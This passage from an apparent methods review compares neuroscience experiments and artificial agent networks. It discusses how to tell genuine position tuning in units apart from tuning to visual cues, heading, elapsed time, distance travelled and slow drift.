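In *Causal Influence of Visual Cues on Hippocampal Directional Selectivity*, Acharya, Aghajan and colleagues (2016) changed the walls in this way for rats foraging on a round platform. They recorded in a real room and in virtual reality, where a harness kept the rat's body in place and the images supplied nearly all the information about direction. They fitted a GLM to each neuron to estimate the effects of position and heading together, so that a rat facing some directions more often than others inside a place field would not create false heading tuning.

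| Walls | Neurons recorded | Share tuned to heading |
|---|---|---|
| Real room, a different cue on each wall | 1,066 | 27% |
| Virtual room, the same cues | 719 | 23% |
| Virtual room, no cues | 230 | 6% |
| Virtual room, the same pattern on every wall | 426 | 7% |
| Virtual room, one pattern 90° wide | 391 | 31% |
| Virtual room, one pattern 11° wide | 424 | 15% |

Chance would give about 5%, so heading tuning almost vanished when the walls gave no information about direction. The identical walls are an important control because they produced plenty of visual motion as the rat turned. With a single pattern on the walls, the neurons' preferred headings also tended to cluster towards it. This is strong evidence that visible cues caused the heading tuning.

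The experiment by Acharya and colleagues does not show whether the neurons responded to seeing the pattern or to a sense of direction that the pattern kept aligned. The single patterns were 4.5 metres from the centre of a platform only 2 metres across, so seeing one of them ahead was almost the same as facing a particular way. Some neurons fired most when the animal faced away from the narrow pattern, which a simple response to seeing it ahead would not explain. The researchers suggest that inhibition might account for this.

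In the real room, 76% of neurons were tuned to position, but only 12% were in the virtual room with the same visual cues. This suggests that the place fields depended on more than the sight of the walls, since most should otherwise have survived. The virtual room removed much of the normal sensation of movement, and perhaps smells and sounds that differed from place to place, so the result does not show which of these the fields required.

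The same five kinds of wall would make a good test for a network. The experimenter could replay one set of paths with each kind and count the units tuned to heading and those tuned to position. A network could keep its heading tuning with blank walls, at least for a while, if it also receives accurate signals about its turns and starts each episode facing a known direction.

### Units that respond to the place being looked at

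A unit may also respond to the place the agent is looking at, regardless of where the agent stands. The network of Franzius and colleagues developed such units when the virtual rat kept its gaze on one spot while moving. Monkeys have similar hippocampal neurons, called spatial view cells. *Evidence against the Detectability of a Hippocampal Place Code* cites these cells as a reason to control for what a subject can see before claiming a place code.

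Experimenters identified spatial view cells by recording neurons in monkeys as they walked around a laboratory. They tracked each monkey's location, head direction and eye position, and used these to work out which spot on the walls it was looking at. They then sorted the firing data by the viewed spot and by each of the three tracked measurements. The cells fired when the monkey looked at a certain spot, even from different places and with different head directions. This comparison requires the monkey to see the same spots from at least two places, because a preference for a spot that is visible from only one place can't be distinguished from a preference for that place.

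A spatial view unit can have a place field even when the agent samples all headings equally at every position. Suppose a unit is active whenever the centre of the agent's view falls on a poster 1 metre wide. From 1 metre directly in front of it, the poster spans 53°, or about 15% of all headings. From 4 metres, it spans 14°, or about 4%. Averaged over headings, the unit's activity is therefore nearly four times as high at 1 metre as at 4 metres.

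An experimenter can test whether a unit in a network responds to the view by calculating where the agent's line of sight meets a wall at each step and averaging the unit's activation for each spot on the wall. If this map predicts held-out activations better than a map of the agent's position does, the unit probably responds to the view. An agent with a very wide field of view sees many spots at once, so the angle and apparent size of each landmark are better variables to use.

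The preferred headings of a spatial view unit all point to one spot, like those of the place cells that Ormond and O'Keefe studied. But those cells also had place fields, whereas an ideal spatial view unit responds equally from anywhere the spot is visible. If the spot is on a poster, moving the poster while leaving the rest of the wall unchanged would show whether the unit responds to the poster or to that part of the room.

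### Places that look alike

If two places look identical, the current view can't explain why a unit responds to one and not the other. In *Coherent encoding of subjective spatial position in visual cortex and hippocampus*, Saleem, Diamanti and colleagues (2018) built such places into a 100-centimetre virtual corridor. A striped pattern and a plaid one each appeared twice, 40 centimetres apart. A purely visual neuron should respond equally to both appearances of a pattern.

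Most neurons in the primary visual cortex responded differently at two positions that looked the same. In the 2,422 neurons that responded within the visually matching stretches, the response at the less preferred position was typically 0.61 times that at the preferred one. Saleem and colleagues chose the preferred position using odd-numbered trials and calculated the ratio from even-numbered ones. Using the same trials for both would have given a ratio below 1 even for a purely visual neuron, since random variation always makes one response larger. Network studies need the same precaution, because differences in speed or recent history make a unit's activation vary between visits to the same position.

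Saleem and colleagues also ruled out several other explanations. Simulated visual neurons that received the corridor's images had a median ratio of 0.97, so small differences between the two views could not account for the effect. In a second corridor, where the matching sections were identical pixel for pixel, the ratio was 0.62. The ratio also stayed well below 1 when they compared only periods of similar running speed. About half the neurons preferred each section, so a general decline in response along the corridor was not the cause.

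These neurons still responded to the patterns, so they were visual neurons whose responses also depended on position. This dependence appeared to follow where the mouse thought it was. Saleem and colleagues trained mice to lick in a reward zone, and when a mouse licked too early, activity in both the visual cortex and the hippocampus indicated a position further along than the true one. A network may similarly confuse two places that look alike, and its position-tuned units should then indicate the wrong place. Visits are therefore worth sorting by the network's own position estimate, if it produces one, as well as by the true position.

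Diamanti, Reddy and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial modulation of visual responses arises in cortex with active navigation*, ran the animal equivalent of testing the encoder alone. Using a similar corridor, they divided the difference between the responses at the two matching positions by the sum of those responses, so an index of 0 means no preference. The median was 0.39 in the primary visual cortex but only 0.07 in its thalamic inputs. The preference for one position therefore seems to arise mainly in the cortex, not in the signals from the eyes.

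The preference also depended on experience and movement. In two mice, the median index in the visual cortex rose from 0.24 on the first day in the corridor to 0.45 on the fifth. When Diamanti and colleagues replayed the video regardless of what the mouse did, the index fell from 0.42 to 0.38 if the mouse was running and from 0.38 to 0.18 if it was resting. A similar test on a network would keep the images and remove or alter the movement signals. If a unit then stops distinguishing the two places, it depended on those signals.

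*Spatial Navigation Engages a Distributed Neural Representation* (2026), a conference abstract, describes recordings from over 20,000 neurons in mice moving through a corridor whose halves looked and sounded the same. In most brain regions, many neurons preferred one half, and the preference was strongest in areas including the primary motor cortex. So even if a unit responds differently in two places that look alike, its main role may not be to represent position.

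A square room with four identical walls and no other features is an easy way to create places that look alike to a network. Rotating the agent's position and heading together by 90° around the centre leaves the image unchanged. If a unit responds only to the current image, its map, averaged over headings, must therefore look the same after a 90° rotation. A unit with a single field in one corner must be using something else, such as memory of the path or a signal about heading.

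In *Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs*, Nikzad, Sarbishegi and colleagues (2026) show how a network can use its history to tell apart places that look the same. Their agent moved at random through grids in which several places showed the same handwritten digit. An image encoder assigned each image to a category. A second module had several internal states for each category and learned how the agent's actions led from one state to another. Two places with the same digit could then have different states because they had different neighbours. Using only images and actions, the model recovered most of the connections between places in four such grids.

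A purity score measures how well a model's state distinguishes places. It is the share of the state's visits that fall in the place where the state occurs most often. The score can also help with ordinary network units if the experimenter counts a unit as active above some threshold. If two places look alike and are visited equally often, a unit tuned to their shared view would score about 0.5, and an ideal unit tuned to one of the two positions would score 1.

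Success on this test has other possible explanations. A unit that counts steps from the start of a corridor or tracks the distance travelled would also distinguish the first striped pattern from the second. A unit might also respond to the room or track as a whole. *Visual Responses in Different Spatial and Global Contexts* (2026), another conference abstract, describes a design that addresses this possibility by placing the same landmark at two matching positions in each of two tracks. A unit tuned to position within a track would respond most strongly at the same position in both tracks, while a unit that only identifies the track would respond equally at the two positions in each.

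### A place that looks different on two visits

The opposite test keeps the place the same and changes its appearance. In *Mouse Visual Cortex Is Modulated by Distance Traveled and by Theta Oscillations* (2020), mice ran around a circular virtual corridor where the landmark at the reward position was sometimes striped and sometimes plaid. Neurons in the hippocampus and the visual cortex responded similarly whichever texture appeared. This makes it less likely that they were responding to one specific texture, but they could still have been responding to the presence of any landmark or to the approaching reward.

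In Nikzad and colleagues' grids, each visit to a place produced a new image of that place's digit, so the encoder could discard differences in handwriting before they reached the map-learning module. A harder test would show a 3 on one visit and a 7 on the next. Each internal state in their model belongs to a single image category, so if the encoder put the 3 and the 7 in different categories, no single state could represent the place on both visits.

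For a recurrent network, the experimenter can change the textures around a place while the agent is elsewhere, then let it return by its usual route. A unit tuned to position should keep its field, while one tuned to the old texture should lose it. If many fields change at once, the network may have treated the altered place as a new room, as Kanitscheider and Fiete's networks did in rooms with different shapes. Changing one wall at a time makes this less likely.

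### Adding the image to a regression model

Look-alike places also help a regression separate position from view. If places A and B give the same images, a model based on the current image predicts the same activation at both. Position can then contribute a lot to the regression for a true place unit, whereas it might contribute nothing in a room where every place looks different.

Repeating the landmarks doesn't always separate position from what is visible, because the surroundings may still make each position unique. In the corridor that Morimoto and colleagues used, two landmarks alternated at 40-centimetre intervals, and the background texture repeated every 52 or 104 centimetres. On 8% of trials, the experimenters swapped the second and third landmarks, and on another 16% they left one of them out. Even so, the whole scene was different at every position, so a model that included all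 of it would have left little for position to explain.

They solved this by giving the model only the part of the scene that a single neuron could plausibly respond to. Neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to a limited part of the visual field, so the model used a window 80° wide and chose the best location for each neuron. The visual variables recorded which landmark or piece of background lay at each angle within the window, and a separate set of variables recorded position. They left out the last 6 centimetres of the corridor because the mouse's position there could almost be worked out from the angle of the end wall.

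In simulations, the detection rate for true position effects depended heavily on the design of the corridor. It was 48% with the 52-centimetre background and the changed landmarks, but fell to 33% without the swapped and missing landmarks and to 16% with the 104-centimetre background. Visual responses also contaminated the estimated position effects more often when the delay between an image and a neuron's response was shorter than 100 milliseconds. A feedforward network usually has no such delay, so the method would depend more on the design of the room.

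Controlling for the entire output of a network's image encoder can hide true position tuning, because that output may contain enough information to reconstruct position. Controlling for only a few simple variables, such as each landmark's angle and size, makes this less likely, but tuning to an omitted visual feature, such as brightness, may then be mistaken for position tuning. The architecture determines which part of the image each convolutional unit receives, so the experimenter can restrict the variables to that part. Recurrent units usually receive information from the whole image, so testing them in places that look alike is more important.

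Morimoto and colleagues warn that an animal may perceive a series of identical corridors if landmarks repeat too often, and may treat each change as a new context if they change too often. Freezing a network's weights stops it from learning to expect the changes, but an unexpected image can still disrupt its hidden state. The experimenter should therefore check that the network still tracks its position accurately in the steps after each change.

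## Telling position apart from elapsed time and distance travelled

If every episode starts at the same point and the agent takes the same route at the same speed, step number, distance travelled and position all change together. Any one determines the other two, so a unit that depends on one will appear to depend on all three. To separate them, the experimenter has to vary the agent's speed and starting point across episodes.

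### Changing the speed and the starting point

Suppose a unit's activation peaks at step 10, when an agent moving at 1 metre per step is 10 metres along a straight track. The unit might be responding to the agent's position, the distance it has travelled, or the number of steps elapsed. It might also be responding, after a six-step delay, to something the agent saw earlier, such as a poster it passed at 4 metres. The table shows where and when each kind of unit would peak in other runs.

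| Unit responds to | 1 m per step, from 0 m | 2 m per step, from 0 m | 1 m per step, from 3 m | Peak position in general (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 10 m, step 10 | 10 m, step 5 | 10 m, step 7 | 10 |
| Distance travelled | 10 m, step 10 | 10 m, step 5 | 13 m, step 10 | start + 10 |
| Elapsed time | 10 m, step 10 | 20 m, step 10 | 13 m, step 10 | start + 10 × speed |
| Poster at 4 m, six steps later | 10 m, step 10 | 16 m, step 8 | 10 m, step 7 | 4 + 6 × speed |

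Doubling the speed identifies the time unit, because its peak moves to 20 metres. The position and distance units both still peak at 10 metres, which the agent now reaches at step 5. These two units would peak together at any speed, because position on a straight track is the starting point plus the distance travelled. Separating them requires a different starting point. When the agent starts at 3 metres, the position unit still peaks at the 10-metre mark, after 7 metres of travel, but the distance unit peaks at the 13-metre mark.

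With many runs, the experimenter can fit one regression to the peaks:

peak position = a + b × speed + c × start

The response is anchored to the room if c is near 0 and to the start of the run if c is near 1. The coefficient b is a delay in steps. For a position unit, both b and c are near 0. Speed should be constant within each run, and speed and starting point should vary independently between runs.

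The track also has to be long enough. On a 15-metre track, an agent moving at double speed would reach the end before the time unit peaked. The experimenter would see only activation that rises towards the end wall, which looks like a place field there.

Changing the start position is only a useful test if the network can detect where it is. A network that tracks position purely from its own movements cannot detect that its start has changed, so its position-tuned units would behave like distance units. The agent needs a landmark, or some time to locate itself, as with the random starts described earlier. A detour is a partial alternative. If the agent goes forward 3 metres, back 3 metres and then forward again, a unit that responds to 10 metres of travel will peak at the 4-metre mark, while a position unit will still peak at the 10-metre mark. However, a unit that responds to displacement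 from the start will also peak at the 10-metre mark, so a detour cannot distinguish it from a position unit.

Changing the speed can also show how a whole agent solves a task. In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026), recurrent agents on a linear track learned to stop in a reward zone that was unmarked on half the trials. The agents still stopped accurately when their speeds differed from those in training, so they were not relying on the number of steps. This is good evidence about the agents' strategy but weaker evidence about any one unit, because a network that navigates by distance can still contain units whose activity tracks elapsed time.

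### Rats running in place on a treadmill

In the best-known animal version of the speed test, Kraus (2013), *Time and distance coding by the hippocampus and medical entorhinal cortex*, recorded neurons while rats ran in place on a treadmill at different speeds. The rats' location and behaviour stayed nearly constant, so neither could easily explain why a neuron fired at a particular moment in the run.

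The review *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?* reports that most hippocampal neurons reflected both elapsed time and distance travelled, to varying extents, while those at the extremes followed only one.

Abramson, Kraus and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible coding of time or distance in hippocampal cells*, reanalysed the data from six rats. The treadmill was in the central stem of a figure-of-eight maze, and the rats received water before and after each run, which kept their snouts at the water port. Each session had 31 to 57 runs, each at a random speed between 35 and 49 centimetres per second. Every run lasted the same time in some sessions and covered the same distance in others.

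For each neuron, they found when its main burst of firing began in each run and how far the rat had run by then. They classified the neuron by whichever measure varied less between runs. A version for network units is

index = (D − T) / (D + T)

where T is the sum of the squared deviations of the peak's step number from its mean. D is the same sum for distance travelled, with each deviation divided by the speed of that run to convert it to steps. The index is 1 for a perfect time unit and −1 for a perfect distance unit.

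| Session type | Neurons | Time cells | Distance cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time | 235 | 159 (68%) | 76 (32%) |
| Fixed distance | 444 | 146 (33%) | 298 (67%) |

The index puts every neuron in one class or the other, so the table has no category for neurons that follow both and does not show how clearly each neuron belongs to its class. The fastest run was only 1.4 times as fast as the slowest, which makes neurons that fire early in a run difficult to classify. A neuron that always fires after 42 centimetres would fire at 1.2 seconds in the slowest run and 0.86 seconds in the fastest, a difference of 0.34 seconds. For one that fires after 420 centimetres, the difference is 3.4 seconds.

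The dependence on session type was significant in five of the six rats. Abramson and colleagues conclude that hippocampal coding adapts to the task. They also point out that time in the fixed-time sessions, and distance in the fixed-distance sessions, indicated how close the rat was to its reward. This suggests another explanation, that some neurons track progress through the run. A neuron that fired whenever a run was three-quarters complete would be classed as a time cell in fixed-time sessions and as a distance cell in fixed-distance sessions, although its response would be the same in both.

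Varying both the duration and the length of runs within one session would avoid this ambiguity in a network experiment. Measuring each peak from the end of the run as well as from the start also helps, because a unit that anticipates the goal will peak at a more consistent number of steps from the end than from the start.

Running is not necessary for firing that depends on time. *Time cell sequences during delay intervals are not dependent on brain state* compared delays when rats ran on a treadmill with delays when the treadmill was off. Between 9% and 12% of neurons fired at a limited time within the delay, whether the treadmill was on or off. Distance cannot explain this firing when the rat is not running. However, most of these neurons peaked in the first five seconds, the part of a run when varying the treadmill speed is least effective at separating time from distance.

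A neuron that follows time or distance on a treadmill, where position is constant, can still be tuned to position when the animal moves around. Kraus found that many neurons that behaved as grid cells when the rats foraged also fired at particular moments on the treadmill. Medical Xpress' *'Odometer neurons' encode distance traveled and elapsed time* (2015) reports that 92% of grid cells fired at specific moments or distances during running.

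A treadmill experiment can be adapted to a network by keeping the image constant while sending movement signals for different speeds, including zero. A unit follows time if its activity peaks at the same step at every speed, and distance if the peak comes sooner at higher speeds and never comes at zero speed. An agent that receives only images would need an endless corridor with a repeating texture instead. Both setups may be unfamiliar to the network, so a unit that stops responding is harder to interpret than one whose peak moves.

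### A cart that repeats the same run

Controlling an animal's speed does not by itself separate time from position. Maidana Capitán, Kropff and Samengo (2018), in *Information-Theoretical Analysis of the Neural Code in the Rodent Temporal Lobe*, analysed recordings from a rat that ran inside a bottomless cart on a 4-metre track. A computer set the cart's position and speed. On every trial the rat ran to the right, turned round and ran back, at two different speeds in each direction.

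Since all trials were identical, the time since the start of a trial determined the rat's position, speed and direction. Maidana Capitán and colleagues wanted this arrangement because it let them measure how much a neuron's firing depended on anything that recurred from trial to trial, including things nobody had thought to record. Their examples include a tug from the cable on the rat's head and the expectation of food at the end of the track.

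By this measure, the firing rates of 49% of hippocampal neurons and 63% of entorhinal neurons carried significant information about time. These neurons are not necessarily time cells. A pure place cell would also qualify, because the rat was in a known place at each moment.

In this design, if time determines position, a neuron's firing cannot carry more information about position than about time. If the two amounts are equal, knowing the time gives no further information about the firing once the position is known. In a simplified example, an agent goes from A to B and back, spending equal time in each of four stages: A outward, B outward, B returning and A returning.

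| Unit active | Information about time (bits) | Information about position (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| At A in both directions | 1 | 1 |
| At A on the outward run only | 0.81 | 0.31 |

Position fully explains the first unit's activity. The second unit must also depend on something else, which could be direction, elapsed time or distance travelled. The return journey makes this comparison possible, because the agent visits each place at two different times. On a one-way run, each unit would score the same for time as for position.

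Identical trials are even less informative in a network without noise. If the experimenter replays the same inputs from the same starting state, every activation is the same on every trial, so step number predicts each unit's activity perfectly. Position then adds nothing to the prediction, even for an ideal place unit. To separate the variables with a simulated cart, the experimenter would have to vary the cart's speed and starting point from trial to trial.

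### Place fields from a built-in delay

Researchers usually have to infer what a network unit responds to, but this is known for the agent in *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* because Lin, Yiu and Leibold wired its memory by hand. The memory units respond to visual features after a fixed delay, like the poster unit in the first table, yet many have place fields.

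The agent learned to find an invisible reward in a maze of 19 by 19 tiles. Walls occupied 15% of the tiles and all looked alike, so the agent could not easily tell where it was from what it saw. It had up to 900 steps to reach the reward from a random starting point.

An image encoder reduced each view to 16 features, and a high threshold kept each one silent about 97.5% of the time. Each feature fed its own chain of 71 memory units, which makes 1,136 units in all. When a feature appeared, it activated the first eight units in its chain, and at every later step the activity moved one unit along. From the eighth unit onwards, the activation of unit j at step t is therefore

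xⱼ(t) = u(t − j + 7) + … + u(t − j)

where u is the strength of the feature. Unit 40, for example, is active if the feature appeared between 33 and 40 steps ago. Training changed the features that entered the chains and how later layers used the chains' activity, but not the chains themselves. The memory units received no other input.

A memory unit's place field is therefore wherever the agent tends to be a certain number of steps after seeing a feature. Units late in a chain can have such a field only if the agent's routes are consistent. Lin, Yiu and Leibold likewise say that activity late in a sequence is informative only if the agent settles on consistent paths. The trained agent did converge on a few habitual paths from its various starting points, often passing through the lower right corner on its way to the goal.

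Spatial information was highest in units that became active about 16 steps after the feature appeared. It declined in units later in the chain, consistent with their broader fields, described earlier. The rise up to step 16 is harder to explain, but one possible reason is that the agent can see a feature from several places and is funnelled into fewer some steps later.

These units are not tuned to position in the sense used here, because their activation would change if the agent reached the same place by a new route. They can still help the agent navigate, because on a habitual route, knowing that a certain feature appeared 30 steps ago is nearly as useful as knowing the location.

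Lin, Yiu and Leibold tested whether units with high spatial information mattered for behaviour. They tested the 128 units in the first layer of the decoder, which combines the memory units' activity with a simple measure of depth, rather than the memory units themselves. They shuffled the output weights of 32 units at a time.

| Units with shuffled output weights | Success rate | Average episode length |
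|---|---|---|
| 32 with the lowest spatial information | 100% | 1,065 frames (133 steps) |
| 32 with the highest spatial information | 4.9% lower | 2,794 frames (349 steps) |

They take this as evidence that the spatial representation contributes causally to navigation. The agent's journeys became more than twice as long, which shows that it relied on the high-scoring units but is weaker evidence that it relied on them for their spatial content. The study measured spatial information in bits per step, a score that doubles if a unit's activation doubles, so the low-scoring group may have consisted largely of units that were hardly ever active. Shuffling the outputs of such units would make little difference, whatever they encoded. Comparing two groups with similar average activation would be a fairer test.

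When the experimenters moved the reward and trained the agent further, the place fields of the memory units shifted. New routes alone could have caused this shift, which researchers might interpret as a new map of the room if they saw it in an animal. The features entering the chains may also have changed. Replaying the old routes through the retrained network would separate the two explanations.

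This agent would also be a good test of the regression on peak positions, because its mechanism is known. If the agent moved half as far per step along the same path, each field should move closer to the place where the agent saw the feature. The fitted delay b should match the unit's place in its chain, and c should be near 0. A method that classified these units as position-tuned would not be reliable for networks whose mechanism is unknown.

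### Slow drift and swapped episodes

A unit can produce a false place field without having a distinct peak. If its activation rises steadily through an episode while the agent gradually moves from west to east, its map will show a field in the east. Even if the agent's movement has no overall direction, its position and the unit's activation can correlate by chance, as any two slowly changing series can.

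Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated ten neurons whose firing rates drifted slowly over 200 trials, along with an unrelated behavioural variable that also drifted. An ordinary regression test found a significant relationship between the two in all 1,000 simulations. Common remedies, including cross-validation within a session, removing trends and circular shifts, could also fail, with false positive rates of up to 100%.

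Harris argues that the error lies in what counts as a repetition. Two time series are correlated only if their relationship holds across repeats of the whole experiment, and 200 trials from one session are a single repeat. The session permutation test described earlier follows from this definition. For a network, it adds up a score V for how well each episode's activations x match the same episode's positions y, and compares the total with totals from swapped episodes:

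Σₛ V(xₛ, yₛ) compared with Σₛ V(xₛ, y_π(s))

where π is a random reassignment of the episodes.

The test is especially useful for ruling out elapsed time. If a unit depends only on step number, its activations are identical in every episode. Swapping the positions then only reorders the scores being summed, so every swapped total equals the real one. Such a unit cannot pass the test, however strongly its activation correlates with position.

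The next table illustrates this with two units, one whose activation rises steadily and one whose activation equals the agent's x coordinate. On the varied routes, x has a correlation of 0.4 with step number in every episode, and the paths are otherwise unrelated. On the habitual route, the agent always moves from west to east at the same constant speed.

| Trajectories | Rising unit, same episode | Rising unit, swapped | Position unit, same episode | Position unit, swapped |
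|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied routes | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Habitual route | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The test separates the two units on varied routes, but both fail it on the habitual route. A unit may therefore fail because it isn't tuned to position or because the routes vary too little for the test to detect the tuning. To check, the experimenter can run the test on a simulated place unit with the same trajectories. If the simulated unit also fails, the test can't show whether the real one is tuned to position, and the agent needs more varied routes or starting points.

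Swapping requires episodes of equal length. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* used 1,000 random permutations and cut every session to the length of the shortest. For an agent whose episodes end at a goal, one very quick success could force the experimenter to discard most of the data, so it is better to leave out the shortest episodes before trimming the rest, although the results then apply only to longer journeys.

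Harris also warns that a third factor may change from session to session and affect both series. If recordings and performance both deteriorate over several days, they will appear related. The same could happen if an experimenter combined episodes from different stages of training, because the agent's routes and its units' activations change as it learns. All the episodes should therefore come from one network with frozen weights.

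If the agent's path does not depend on the network, a stronger test is what Harris calls the pseudosession method, which compares the real path with many new ones generated by the same random process. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* used it for the side on which a stimulus appeared, which the experimenters had randomised. The method suits networks such as Cueva and Wei's, where a program generates the path and the network only tracks it. The experimenter can generate 999 alternative paths in seconds, and a single episode is enough. For an agent that chooses its own actions, swapping episodes is better, because the agent's path and activations influence each other.

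Neither test removes confounds, so units that respond to heading or speed will also pass. Units that respond to distance travelled will pass too if the agent's speed varies between episodes. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* similarly describes a permutation test as strong support for a relationship between a neuron and behaviour, but finds no easy way to identify exactly what the neuron represents.

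A simple follow-up is to map early and late steps separately, using only places the agent visited in both periods. A position unit has the same field in both maps, while a unit whose activation rises steadily over time has two fairly flat maps at different activation levels, as long as each period is short enough that the activation hardly changes within it.

### Time cells in trained agents

Neuroscientists call neurons "time cells" if they fire at a particular moment in an interval, such as the delay between a stimulus and a choice. Trained networks have units with similar responses, but such a response is weak evidence that a unit encodes elapsed time, just as a place field is weak evidence that it encodes position.

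Lin, Huang and Richards (2023), in *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, trained 50 agents with 128 recurrent units on each of two tasks. In one, the agent had to judge which of two stimuli lasted longer. In the other, which does not require keeping track of time, it saw a stimulus on the left or right, waited, and then had to choose the opposite side. After training, they froze the weights and recorded 5,000 episodes.

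A unit counted as a time cell if its average activation over the interval carried more information about time than shuffled data did, and if its pattern was reliable across trials. Networks trained on either task had many time cells, but almost every unit in the untrained networks also met the criteria. This makes sense because a recurrent network that receives no new input during a delay passes through much the same series of states on every trial, so any unit whose activation changes during the delay will carry information about time.

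Ramping cells, units whose activation steadily rises or falls, appeared only after training and were more common in the timing task, so they seem to be a better sign that a network has learned something about time. But when Lin and colleagues disabled time cells or ramping cells, performance fell no more than when they disabled the same number of random units.

Another version of the memory task let the agent move around a triangular arena during the delay. Many units still looked like time cells or ramping cells. The experimenters then measured how much information the units carried about stimulus, time and location together, and randomised each variable in turn. Randomising location reduced the information significantly, but randomising time did not do so significantly (p = 0.12). Much of the apparent time tuning could therefore have come from the agent being in certain places at certain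 moments, which is the reverse of a false place field.

This result does not rule out time tuning. If each agent usually followed similar routes during the delay, location would carry much of the same information as time, so randomising time would remove little information. The comparison also pooled units from all 50 agents, so a few units tuned to time could go unnoticed. Each agent received an image of the arena from above, which showed its location at every step. Position might be less dominant in an agent with a first-person view.

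*Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations*, a newer paper, leaves the same ambiguity. It sorts units by the transition at which each is most active along a path through its maze, and finds that different units peak at different points. The number of transitions so far and the agent's location change together along any one path, so the units could be tuned to either. Comparing paths that reach the same node after different numbers of transitions would distinguish the two possibilities.

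Time can also affect how place fields develop without being what the units encode. In *Time Makes Space*, a recurrent network learned to reconstruct incomplete sensory signals from an agent's continuous movement through a room. With typical settings, about 10% of the hidden units were active, and about 80% of those had spatial information above 5, compared with 0.29 for the inputs. The experimenters froze the weights and made the maps while the agent wandered freely, so it could return to the same place at different times. Elapsed time is therefore unlikely to explain these fields, even though the network needed temporally continuous experience to develop them.
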